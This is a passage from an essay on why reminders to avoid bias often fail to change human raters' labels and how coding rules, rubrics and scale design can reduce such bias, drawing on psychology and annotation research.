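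The evidence is better for a narrower rule, that a reminder should name the one cue raters are supposed to ignore. Axt and colleagues tested this directly on thousands of people, and the results of the spelling experiment are consistent with it. But a project that warns its raters about party names should expect no improvement in how they treat dialect. Naming the cue also doesn't guarantee that a reminder will work. At Ohio State, every reminder that mentioned bias named race and gender, but scores did not change.

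## Why a reminder can leave the bias in place

A rater can read a reminder, agree with it and still give the same labels. Wilson and Brekke (1994) offered an explanation in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* that later research often returns to. They use "mental contamination" for a judgement the person wouldn't want to make, caused by mental processing they are unaware of or can't control. To correct it, a rater must notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgement accordingly. A rater who fails to meet any of these conditions leaves the bias in place or replaces it with another. If 70% of raters met each of the four conditions, independently of the others, only 24% would meet them all.

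### What a reminder supplies

Raters learn from a reminder that bias exists, but not whether it affected the score they just gave an essay, and a biased score feels like any other. Naming the cue helps them know what to look for, which fits Axt and colleagues' finding that asking people to avoid one bias hardly reduced the others.

Reminders to avoid bias mostly address motivation, and raters are often well motivated already. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) asked students how hard they had tried to ignore their feelings about a speaker while judging the speaker's proposal. Students who had been told to do this averaged 8.2 on an 11-point scale, but those who hadn't still averaged 6.9.

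People may intend to be less biased without acting differently. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large professional services firm, where some employees watched an hour-long video about gender bias or bias in general, with strategies for controlling it. They acknowledged gender bias more readily and expressed more support for women than colleagues who watched a video on an unrelated subject. But they were no more likely to support women when they later had the chance to mentor new employees or nominate someone for recognition.

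Raters usually learn the direction of the bias only from an informational reminder, and its size is harder to give them. The percentages in the French email described the average student of earlier years, but a rater needs to know the size of their own bias on the item they are rating.

A reminder to avoid bias does not give raters the ability to correct for it. A rater who has read an essay with the author's name on it would have to work out what they would have thought without the name. Marks and Arkes (2010), in *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, ran eight experiments on a similar problem, in which people had to disregard information they had already received. Success depended on whether people could keep track of where their knowledge had come from. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) also reviews evidence that trying to control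 a thought can make it more intrusive when people are stressed, hurried or distracted, and raters paid per item are often in a hurry.

Reminders can fail in many ways, so their results should be mixed. In a passage reprinted by Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of an influence sometimes removed it, sometimes removed only part of it, sometimes led people to overcorrect and sometimes did nothing. Their detailed example is priming. People who have recently thought about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. When they realise that they had kindness in mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. The evidence for priming is weak, though. McCarthy and colleagues (2018) repeated a classic experiment on hostility priming in more than twenty laboratories and found an effect close to zero.

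### Correcting by guesswork

Raters who try to correct a bias have to rely on their own beliefs about it. According to the flexible correction model, which Wegener and Petty developed in the 1990s, people adjust their judgement to offset the direction and size of the influence they believe something had on them, whatever the real influence was. If their belief is wrong, they may correct too little or too much, create a bias where there was none, or strengthen an existing bias by correcting in the wrong direction. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to jury instructions, which often require jurors to disregard something they have heard.

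Petty and colleagues tested the model on 120 students at Ohio State University. The students first read an interview in which a college official either praised them at the expense of the rival University of Michigan or praised Michigan at their expense. They then read a speech in which he argued for compulsory final-year exams. Just before the students gave their opinion of the exams, the experimenters asked half of them not to let their view of the speaker influence it. Without that request, the proposal scored 0.53 points higher on a standardised scale when the likable speaker made it. With the request, it scored 0.30 points higher when the dislikable speaker made it. The original bias was only marginally significant, but the change was clearly significant (p < 0.01).

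The reminder didn't make the students think harder about the speech, and they had apparently just moved their answers. Half of them had read strong arguments and half had read weak ones, and the quality of the arguments affected their opinions as much with the reminder as without it. Similarly, Axt and Lai found in *Reducing Discrimination* that warnings about favouritism in selection tasks affected how far people's mistakes favoured one group, while changes in how long they spent on each decision affected how many mistakes they made. A reminder about bias therefore probably won't improve careless work.

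In a second experiment, with 56 students, Petty and colleagues produced an overcorrection. Some students had to remember a seven-digit number while they read, and believed that the exams were ten years away. Others had to remember one digit and expected the exams next year, so they had good reason to pay attention. Without a reminder, the distracted students liked the proposal much more when it came from the likable speaker (12.1 against 6.0, on a scale from −16 to 16), while the attentive students rated it almost the same for both speakers (9.0 against 8.4). With a reminder, both groups corrected by similar amounts, so the attentive students, who had almost no bias to remove, ended up favouring the speaker who had insulted them. Each condition had only about seven students, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

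Other students didn't correct at all. Midway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team, and Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions tried less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker, who had worked at Michigan, and the reminder had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct a dislike that is very strong and perhaps feels justified. If so, a reminder will help least when a coder detests the party whose manifesto they are reading.

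The average score can also hide bias when some raters overcorrect and others don't correct at all. If a cue adds 0.3 points to every rater's score, and a reminder leads half the raters to subtract 0.6 points and the other half to subtract nothing, the average bias falls to zero but each rater's score is still off by 0.3 points.

| Raters | Bias before the reminder | Correction | Bias after the reminder |
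|---|---|---|---|
| One half | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Other half | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Every rating of an item with the cue is still off by 0.3, apart from noise. But the average cue effect in a matched-cue test would now be zero, so the reminder would appear to have removed the bias completely.

How much this matters depends on how many raters label each item. With one rater per item, the labels are as inaccurate as before, and two equally good items can end up 0.6 points apart depending on who rated them. With three randomly chosen raters, the root-mean-square error that the cue leaves in the average rating falls to 0.17, and with 25 raters to 0.06. Averaging couldn't remove the bias while raters shared it, but the reminder has turned it into disagreement, which averages out, so the reminder may be enough for a project with many raters per item.

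Detecting the split takes many labels from each rater. If the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 1, measuring one rater's cue effect with a standard error of 0.15 requires about 90 items with the cue and 90 without.

Knowing the correct average bias doesn't solve the problem either, because the bias can vary between items. Suppose the cue adds 0.6 points to ambiguous items and nothing to clear ones, and half the items are ambiguous. The average bias is again 0.3. If raters learn this from an informational reminder and subtract 0.3 from every item with the cue, the ambiguous items are still 0.3 too high and the clear ones become 0.3 too low. This halves the average squared error but introduces errors on the clear items, which the raters had been judging correctly.

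### When the cue changes how the evidence looks

Subtracting a bias makes sense only if the rater has an accurate impression underneath it, but an experiment on the halo effect suggests that the impression itself can change. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology lecturer. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview but cold and distrustful in the other, where he explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

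Most students who saw the warm lecturer found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms followed the same pattern. His accent divided the first group about evenly and irritated the overwhelming majority of the second. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm interview, the researchers showed the recordings without sound to another 34 students, who gave his looks and mannerisms almost the same ratings in both. (This check couldn't cover the accent, which may have been softer when he was being friendly.)

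The students did not notice that their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings. When the researchers asked 34 of them about this, most said that it hadn't. They asked another 56 whether the lecturer's looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold lecturer said that these had made them like him less. When questioned further, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. In a companion paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson review evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

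A reminder to disregard their liking for the lecturer would do little to help these students, because they experienced the accent itself as irritating. However, they were rating how they would feel about each feature if they took his course, and an accent may really be more irritating in an unpleasant teacher. Such feelings would have less effect on a count of the claims in an essay that come with evidence. The students' denials do not prove that the process was unconscious, either. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* shows that comparing people's performance with their reports of awareness is generally not enough to establish two separate processes.

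### Seeing bias in other people

Raters can also accept that a bias exists but assume that the reminder is meant for somebody else. Boring and Philippe suggest that purely normative messages may fail for this reason. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people consider themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, students who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of people's tendency to do this. Afterwards, 63% still maintained that their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% thought they had been too modest.

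Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people see more bias in others than in themselves because they use different evidence. People judge others' bias by what those others do, but look for their own by examining their thoughts. The process that produced the bias isn't visible in those thoughts, so they conclude that they were objective.

People can know that a procedure is biased and still see themselves as objective after using it. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014), participants rated paintings by a method they recognised as biased. Their ratings were biased, but they still described themselves as relatively objective, and more objective than they had expected to be.

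Raters who don't see their own bias may need evidence about their own judgements. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* repeats an older observation that decision makers may not see their fallibility until they are "personally confronted with it". Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Stereotypes*, tested a similar idea on teachers in Italian schools, who gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils of comparable ability. Teachers who learned their own score on a test of implicit stereotypes before grading narrowed the gap. In a second experiment, a general warning had a similar average effect, which supports using reminders. But the teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes responded only to their own scores, not to the general warning.

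### Vague criteria

A rater told only to "rate the quality of this essay" has to decide what quality is and how much of it the essay has, and expectations about the author can influence both decisions. Dovidio and Gaertner (2000), in *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, had white students judge a Black or white applicant for a job as a peer counsellor. The students did not discriminate when the applicant's qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but when the qualifications were mixed, they recommended the white applicant 76% of the time and the Black applicant 45%.

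An older experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is harder to explain by ambiguity. Landy and Sigall (1974) had male students grade an essay that supposedly came from either an attractive or an unattractive woman. The attractive woman got higher marks, especially when the essay was poor. A poor essay isn't necessarily ambiguous, so the graders may have been making excuses for the writer instead of using her looks to judge something unclear.

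Expectations can bias a label even if the rater has no dislike of anyone. Suppose a rater's score is a weighted average:

score = w × what the item shows + (1 − w) × what the rater expects from this author

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence in the item is clearer. If two identical items have different authors, the difference between their scores is (1 − w) times the difference in expectations. Suppose coders expect a statement from the Greens to be one point friendlier to immigration than the same statement from an unnamed party. If w is 0.7, the bias is 0.3 points. If clearer criteria raise w to 0.9, the bias falls to 0.1 points, although the coders' expectations haven't changed.

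Relying on expectations is a mistake here only because the task is to code the sentence alone. A reminder to ignore the party is in effect an instruction to set w to 1. But the reminder doesn't make the sentence any clearer, so the coder must rely on something else or answer "neither". The formula also predicts a larger party effect for more ambiguous sentences, but the Austrian experiment did not confirm this.

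### Pressure and resistance

Some raters may understand a reminder but resent it. Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, tested the effect of pressure on 103 non-Black students in Toronto. One group read a brochure that urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. Another read a brochure that emphasised choice and explained why reducing prejudice was worthwhile. A third read only introductory information defining prejudice. On a questionnaire about racism, students who read the brochure urging them to comply scored as more prejudiced than those who read only the definition, and students who read the brochure about choice scored as less prejudiced.

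In a second experiment, 109 students answered questions and wrote sentences about either their obligation to be unprejudiced or their personal reasons for being unprejudiced. A comparison group got neutral questions. Prejudice scores averaged 4.43 in the obligation group, 4.04 in the comparison group and 3.71 in the personal-reasons group. The groups ranked in the same order on a reaction-time measure of racial bias.

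Legault and colleagues attribute the increase to reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom by doing the opposite of what someone demands. Their evidence for this is indirect. In the first experiment, students who read the controlling brochure were as personally motivated to avoid prejudice as those in the definition group, so a loss of motivation can't explain their higher scores. The experiments were also small, and they measured attitudes instead of ratings of items. Ayllón and Zamora suggest that reactance also explains the backlash at Girona, where the task was closer to labelling, but they too inferred it from the scores.

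Reactance predicts that telling raters "You must not discriminate" will do worse than explaining what the labels are for and why the cue makes them less useful. It also predicts that repeating an unwelcome reminder before every item, which labelling software makes easy, will make things worse.

### Does a hidden attitude have to be involved?

The Iowa State text described the bias as unconscious, and many people conclude that such a bias is too deeply rooted for a paragraph to remove. The usual word for it is "implicit", but researchers don't agree on what that means. Yumusak explains in *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious* that some use it to mean a lack of control and others a lack of introspective awareness. The difference matters because information could help a rater who is unaware of a bias, but not one who knows about it and can't control it. Schmader and colleagues use "implicit bias"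 for biased treatment by a person who means to be fair but lacks the awareness or ability to manage the bias, and they stress that it need not be unconscious.

Much of the research relies on the implicit association test, in which people press keys to sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do is scored as having an automatic preference for white people. Since the test doesn't rely on stated opinions, it can pick up associations that people wouldn't report, and many people who sincerely reject prejudice show this preference.

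Researchers can shift these scores, but not for long. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II* (Lai et al., 2016) tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 participants. All nine reduced the preference immediately, but none had an effect several hours to several days later. This could be because the associations were deeply rooted and soon returned, or because the interventions had only changed what was on people's minds while they took the test. Even the immediate changes do not always replicate. Kurdi and colleagues (2024) ran two close replications of a well-known experiment in which exposure to admired Black people and notorious white people had reduced the preference, and found no shift.

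Changing scores on implicit measures doesn't appear to change behaviour either. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. It found mostly small changes in implicit measures and no evidence that those changes led to changes in behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session, so they provide little evidence about longer programmes. One such programme treats bias as a habit that people can break with motivation, awareness and effort. In a trial with 292 people, Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) found that it raised concern about discrimination for at least two weeks, but implicit bias scores fell just as they did in the control group.

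Another criticism is that the test predicts individual behaviour only weakly. For tests of racial attitudes, Greenwald and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of 0.24 with behaviour and judgements, and a later analysis by Oswald and colleagues (2013) found 0.15. Suppose a project selected the half of its applicants with the lowest scores. If scores and behaviour are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 55 of every 100 people selected would be in the half of applicants whose behaviour is less biased, compared with 50 if the project selected at random. With a correlation of 0.24, about 58 would be.

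Defenders of the test have two good replies. First, unreliable measurement makes any real relationship look weaker. Greenwald and Lai (2020) put the average correlation between two sittings of the same test at 0.50. If the measures of behaviour were equally unreliable, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.30. Second, small effects add up over many people and decisions. In addition, if raters all have a bias to about the same degree, no test can rank them well on it. Weak prediction is therefore a strong argument against using the test to screen raters, but a weak argument against the existence of a shared bias.

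Philosophers have used experiments on reducing bias to argue about what implicit bias is, for instance whether it consists of simple associations between ideas. Byrd (2019), in *What We Can (And Can't) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments*, examines how much such experiments can settle. A labelling project doesn't need to resolve this question, since many of the biases in earlier experiments have a more ordinary explanation. A coder can infer something from the name of the Freedom Party without any hidden attitude, having learned from years of reading the news that party names are informative. The habit carries over to a task where the name shouldn't count. Similarly, teachers spend much of their working lives marking down spelling errors, so it isn't surprising that they also give lower scores for argument when a text contains them.

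An experiment on party labels suggests that habit is only part of the explanation. In *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, Diogo Ferrari describes a survey that asked 798 US adults for their opinions on eight policies. Some learned which party supported each policy, and some also read a warning that relying too heavily on party endorsements can be misleading. Among Republicans, the warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement by 13.8 percentage points. The corresponding reduction among Democrats was 6 points and less certain, and in some conditions the warning didn't significantly reduce the bias. Ferrari suggests that a warning can make people think again when they use the party as a shortcut because they lack information, but not when they follow it out of loyalty. Neither reason for following the party requires an attitude that people are unaware of, since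 partisans generally know which party they support.

The students knew whether they liked the Belgian lecturer, and they had formed that opinion only minutes earlier. They didn't know that it had affected their other ratings, including the one for his accent, so even this result doesn't require a hidden attitude. A hidden attitude is most plausible for race and gender, where people have reasons to conceal their views from others and from themselves. But the teaching-evaluation trials don't establish one, because a lower score for a woman could equally come from a conscious expectation about how a good lecturer behaves.

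### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true at once, for different raters or for the same rater on different items. But they call for different remedies, and some imply that a popular remedy will do little.

| Why the bias persists | What should help | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Raters don't notice the influence | Naming the cue, or hiding it | General appeals to fairness |
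| Raters guess how much to correct | Hiding the cue, or averaging many raters | Urging raters to try harder |
| The cue changes how the evidence looks | Hiding the cue until the score is final | A warning after raters have seen the item |
| Raters think the reminder is for others | Showing raters the bias in their own labels | Statistics about other people |
| The criteria are vague | Specific coding rules and practice examples | Stronger motivation |
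| Pressure provokes resistance | Giving reasons, or changing the task without an appeal | Sterner or more frequent reminders |
| Raters act on automatic associations | Hiding the cue, or allowing time to reconsider | A single session meant to change the associations |

Hiding the cue, such as an author's name, should work under almost every explanation, so we would learn little from its success about which one is right. Specific coding rules are a better test. If vague criteria are the main problem, such rules should shrink the bias even when raters can still see the author's name and nobody has mentioned bias. But if the name changes how raters see the evidence, they will apply the same rule more generously to one author than to another, and part of the bias will remain.

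## Writing coding rules and choosing the scale

Coding rules are written criteria that link observable features of an item to a label. Unlike a reminder to avoid bias, they change what the rater has to decide. A teacher judging whether a child's story is "at grade level" must first work out what that means, and expectations about the child can influence the answer. Deciding whether the story recounts an event in some detail takes less guesswork. The rules also don't need to mention bias, so raters have no accusation to resent and don't have to estimate how much to correct their judgments.

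### A rubric for a second-grader's story

The education researcher David Quinn (2020) describes a matched-cue test of this idea in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. In the test, 1,549 American teachers read a short handwritten story, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about a weekend with his brother and a friend. The brother was called Dashawn in half the teachers' copies and Connor in the rest, and the copies were otherwise identical. Quinn used the name to signal the boy's race because stating it openly might have made teachers suspicious.

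Each teacher rated the story twice. The first scale had seven points, from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what any of them required. On the next screen was a rubric, a scale that describes the work expected at each level. The lowest of its four levels was for a story that fails to describe an event, the second for one that tries to, the third for one with some detail, and the fourth for a full, well-developed account.

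On the vague scale, about 35% of teachers put the "Connor" story at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the "Dashawn" story, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding. With the rubric, about 37% of teachers in both groups put the story at the third level or above. Because the stories were identical, these results are evidence about bias as well as agreement.

The evidence that the rubric made the difference is weaker than these figures suggest. With about 775 teachers per version, the 4.7-point gap has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so it is barely significant. The gap under the rubric is about as uncertain, and a remaining gap of 4 points would still fit the data. The change in the gap between the two scales is 1.4 standard errors if each teacher's two ratings were uncorrelated, and 2 if their correlation was 0.5.

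The order of the two scales wasn't random either. Teachers always used the rubric second, because Quinn didn't want its criteria to influence their ratings on the vague scale. But the first rating could still affect the second. Teachers may have read the story more carefully the second time, or noticed the name and wondered about the purpose of the survey, either of which could have reduced bias in the second rating. A wish to be consistent would have had the opposite effect, by carrying the first rating's bias over into the second. A cleaner experiment would randomise the order or give each teacher only one of the scales.

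Besides differing in clarity, one scale had seven points and the other four, which Quinn notes may have affected how much bias showed up. Teachers could also consider grammar, spelling and imagination when judging grade level, while the rubric covered only how well the boy recounted an event. The rubric may have removed the bias by leaving out the qualities on which the teachers were biased. Because everyone rated the same story, the experiment can't show whether the rubric helps teachers tell good stories from bad ones.

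In exploratory analyses, the gap on the vague scale was about 8 points among white teachers and 7 among women, while teachers of colour and men showed no clear gap. Neither a test of implicit stereotypes nor a question about warmth towards Black and white Americans predicted which teachers were more biased, although only 675 teachers had valid scores on the implicit test. These results are another reason to change the task rather than try to screen out biased raters.

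### How many points should a scale have?

The number of points on a scale can affect ratings even when the question stays the same. In *Scaling Down Inequality*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) studied a large North American university that changed its teaching evaluations from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, women received lower ratings than men on the ten-point scale, and the gap was much smaller on the six-point scale.

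The university didn't randomly assign the scales, so another change at about the same time could have contributed to the result. Rivera and Tilcsik therefore ran a survey experiment in which all participants read the same lecture transcript, but the instructor's gender and the number of points on the scale varied randomly. Participants again rated the woman lower than the man on the ten-point scale, and the gap was smaller on the six-point scale. Because the experiment held the teaching constant, it complements the first study's evidence from real students and teachers.

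Having fewer points does not by itself explain this. Suppose a cue lowers a rater's impression by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. That scale has nine steps and a six-point scale has five, so each step on the shorter scale equals 1.8 points on the longer one. If impressions are spread evenly, the cue lowers the six-point rating by one step in one case out of six, so the average loss is still 0.3 points on the ten-point scale.

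Rivera and Tilcsik argue that a ten suggests perfection in a way that a six does not, and that people associate brilliance more readily with men. If they are right, the shorter scale did not change the stereotype but gave raters less opportunity to express it. A project should then pay less attention to the number of points than to what raters think the top score requires. A five-point scale that ends in "genius" could easily produce more bias than a ten-point scale with a plain description of each level.

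A short scale can also close the gap between men's and women's ratings by losing information. If nearly every teacher gets the top mark, men and women score about the same, but the ratings barely distinguish excellent teachers from competent ones.

### Guidelines and disagreement between groups

In data labelling, the rules are usually guidelines, which can run from one sentence to hundreds of pages. *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the choice of guideline affects how much groups of raters differ. Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments in text, and researchers in the field disagree about what counts as an argument.

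The researchers took 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage and adapted the guidelines of four earlier studies to them. One set was not public, so they rebuilt it from the description in that study's paper. They recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one of the four sets at random and labelled about ten sentences. Every sentence received 16 labels, one for each combination of guideline set and group.

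| What raters had to look for | Gap by politics | Gap by gender | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinionated statement that resembles a claim | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | Not significant |
| The same, backed by evidence or reasoning | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

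With the three more demanding guidelines, men and conservatives found more arguments than women and liberals did, and conservative men found the most. Adding requirements therefore did not make the groups' counts more similar. The groups found arguments about equally often with the loosest guideline, but raters showed low agreement on which sentences contained them. A project that chose its guideline by rater agreement alone could therefore pick one with a larger gap between groups.

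These gaps may reflect leniency rather than bias. Conservative men may have accepted more sentences of every kind, which in the scoring model is a difference in severity. Showing bias would require evidence that raters accepted weak arguments more readily when they liked the conclusion. The tests also somewhat overstate significance because they treat the roughly ten labels from each rater as independent. A significant gap under one guideline but not another doesn't establish that the two guidelines differ.

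Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also compared the new labels with one original research team's published labels for the same sentences. Under three of the four guidelines, the liberals' labels matched the published ones best. The researchers infer that the original raters were probably liberal, and mostly women. If so, anyone who checked new raters against those published labels would have found conservative men the least accurate, partly because of who the original raters were.

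### Muscles instead of moods

Some tasks allow more concrete rules. Psychologists have a system for describing facial expressions as combinations of muscle movements. In this system, a happy face has raised cheeks and lip corners pulled up. A rater could record these two movements, and a formula could then assign the label "happy".

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used such movements to check existing labels for gender bias. They ran software that detects the movements on several collections of photographs, then compared the labels given to men and women whose faces showed the same ones. In a collection of about 92,000 faces from the web, 87% of the women with both movements were labelled happy, compared with 80% of the men. When only the lip corners were up, the figures were 77% and 66%. Two other web collections with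 human labels showed similar gaps, and men were more likely than women to be labelled angry.

In two collections of photographs taken in laboratories, the gaps were not significant. Chen and Joo suggest this is because experts had vetted those images, while untrained people had labelled the web photographs. But the laboratory collections are small. In one, 49% of women and 38% of men were labelled happy when only their lip corners were raised. That gap is as large as the one in the web photographs, but it was not significant because there were so few pictures.

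Errors in the software are a more serious weakness in the web results. It detected raised cheeks correctly about 86% of the time for both sexes, and Chen and Joo conclude that any remaining gap must come from the human labels. But equal accuracy can still produce a gap if women in the photographs really smile more often. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling, and the software is right 86% of the time. Among the faces it classes as smiling, 90% of the women and 80% of the men really are, so raters who never made a mistake would still produce a ten-point gap. Earlier experiments cited by Chen and Joo did find that people see women as happier than men when their smiles are equally strong, so the bias is probably real, but its size in these collections is uncertain.

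Chen and Joo suggest, plausibly, that muscle coding might help because each movement involves a small part of the face, so the person's gender has little influence on the coding, whereas people who name an emotion look at the whole face. They didn't test this on raters. Instead, they trained a computer model to treat faces with similar muscle movements alike, which cut the model's gender gap from 5.9 percentage points to 0.6 on a test set with equal shares of happy men and women. It is still unknown whether raters who coded muscles first would produce less biased labels.

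### One standard or many

Before writing detailed rules, a project has to choose between what Röttger and colleagues call the prescriptive approach, in which raters apply one written standard, and the descriptive approach, in which they give their own views.

The prescriptive approach suits a project that needs consistent decisions. When two raters disagree, either one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, and the project team can find out which. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. The main drawbacks are the work of writing the rules and the risk that they leave out the views of people who had no part in writing them. The rules will also never cover everything. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked guidelines for Facebook moderators that ran to 300 pages.

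The descriptive approach is right for projects that study disagreement itself, because strict rules would suppress it. It is expensive, though, because each item needs dozens or hundreds of raters from the relevant population to represent opinion fairly. Taking a majority vote afterwards would defeat the purpose by discarding the minority views the project set out to record.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends matching the definition to this decision, with a looser definition and fewer criteria for a descriptive project. Röttger and colleagues warn that leaving the decision open produces labels that neither apply one standard nor represent a range of opinion. The low agreement in their experiment showed that a short definition isn't enough to create a common standard.

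### Rewriting "Is this comment offensive?"

Suppose a local newspaper wants to remove comments that attack people, and asks its raters "Is this comment offensive?" The question has several possible meanings. One rater might object to swearing, another to a political opinion, and a third to anything that would upset the person it was about. Since the newspaper wants consistent decisions, the prescriptive approach fits. It could replace the question with four others:

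1. Does the comment refer to a person or a group of people?
2. Does it insult them, or compare them to an animal, a disease or rubbish?
3. Does it threaten them, wish them harm, or demand that they be kept out of a place, job or service because of the group they belong to?
4. Is the writer only quoting or criticising somebody else's words?

The decision rule is to remove the comment if the answer to question 1 is yes, the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, and the answer to question 4 is no. Otherwise, the comment stays. The rater answers the questions and the software applies the rule, so raters don't have to form an overall impression.

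Raters will still meet borderline cases, and the guidelines should settle the common ones in advance:

- "What an idiotic policy" stays, because a policy is not a person.
- "Only an idiot would vote for this" goes, because it insults the people who vote for it.
- "He called me an idiot at the meeting" stays, because the writer is reporting an insult.
- Swearing counts only if it is aimed at someone.

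Here are two example comments. Comment A is "Damn bus ain't never on time, I'm sick of this shit." Comment B is "With the greatest respect, families from the Northfield estate should not be allowed to use our library."

| Question | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refers to people? | No | Yes |
| 2. Insult or degrading comparison? | No | No |
| 3. Threat, wish of harm or exclusion? | No | Yes |
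| 4. Only quoting or criticising? | No | No |
| Result | Stays | Removed |

A rater with only the original question might well have made the opposite decision on both comments. Comment A contains two swear words and nonstandard grammar, which could trigger a stereotype about the writer, but it attacks nobody. Comment B is polite but demands that the paper's readers shut their neighbours out of a public service. The rules ask raters to consider what each comment does to other people, and none of the four answers depends on the writer's dialect.

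Storing the answers as well as the final decision is useful if the policy changes. If the newspaper later decides to permit insults against politicians, it can add one question about the target and keep the existing answers. The answers also show where raters disagree. If raters disagree only on question 2, the guidelines need more examples of insults.

The form of the rule affects which mistakes are common. Suppose raters answer each question correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent. They would remove comment A about 0.5% of the time, because several errors would have to occur together. But they would miss comment B about 14% of the time, because one wrong answer to question 1, 3 or 4 is usually enough to keep it up. Joining conditions with "and" therefore makes raters more likely to leave comments up. If missing an attack is the worse mistake, the newspaper could send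 comments to a second rater when only one condition fails.

The layout of the questions also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five screen layouts. When both labels appeared on one screen as options to select, raters marked 51.6% of the tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. When the two questions about each tweet came on consecutive screens, raters marked about 59% as offensive. Raters marked the highest share as hate speech, 33.5%, when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language.

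Kern and colleagues' experiment shows that splitting one question into several can change the labels even if the definitions stay the same. A newspaper that introduced the four questions and a new layout together therefore couldn't tell which had changed its removal rate. The experiment doesn't show which layout is best, because Kern and colleagues had no correct answers to compare these labels with.

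Simple questions can also favour particular answers. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) studied how people understand the connection between two neighbouring sentences. If one sentence reports Caesar's assassination and the next a new series of civil wars, a reader could take the wars as a result of the killing or simply as the next event. Some workers chose a linking word, such as "consequently" or "in addition", while others turned one sentence into a question that the other answered, such as "What is the result of...?" The researchers converted both kinds of response into the same set of labels for 1,200 pairs of sentences.

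Neither method was neutral, and each brought out some connections better than others. Pyatkin and colleagues found benefits in combining labels from both. A team unsure of its wording could similarly draft two versions of its questions and try both on a small sample. Items that get different labels under the two versions need a closer look.

### How coding rules go wrong

The people who write the rules can build their own bias into them. Question 3 in the newspaper's list forbids demands to exclude people because of their group, but the rule's author has to decide which groups count. An author who sympathises with second-home owners may want to remove the comment "Second-home owners shouldn't get a say in village planning", while one who blames them for high house prices may want to keep it. Diligent raters will then apply the author's choice to thousands of comments. People with different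 politics should therefore review the rules before labelling starts, preferably including some from the groups that the comments discuss.

Examples can steer raters in unintended ways. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions or other short texts that crowd workers had written to test language models. They looked for recurring phrases in the examples given in the instructions. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant pattern, which then appeared in about 61% of what the workers wrote. In one dataset, the pattern "What is the name" appeared in 36% of the examples and about 59% of the workers' questions.

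The workers might have used those patterns anyway, because they suited the task. To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples. For questions about the duration of events, 68% began with "how long" when the instructions included examples and 38% when they didn't. For another task, the use of "What is the name" fell from 32% to 8% without examples. The sample was small, but the differences are large.

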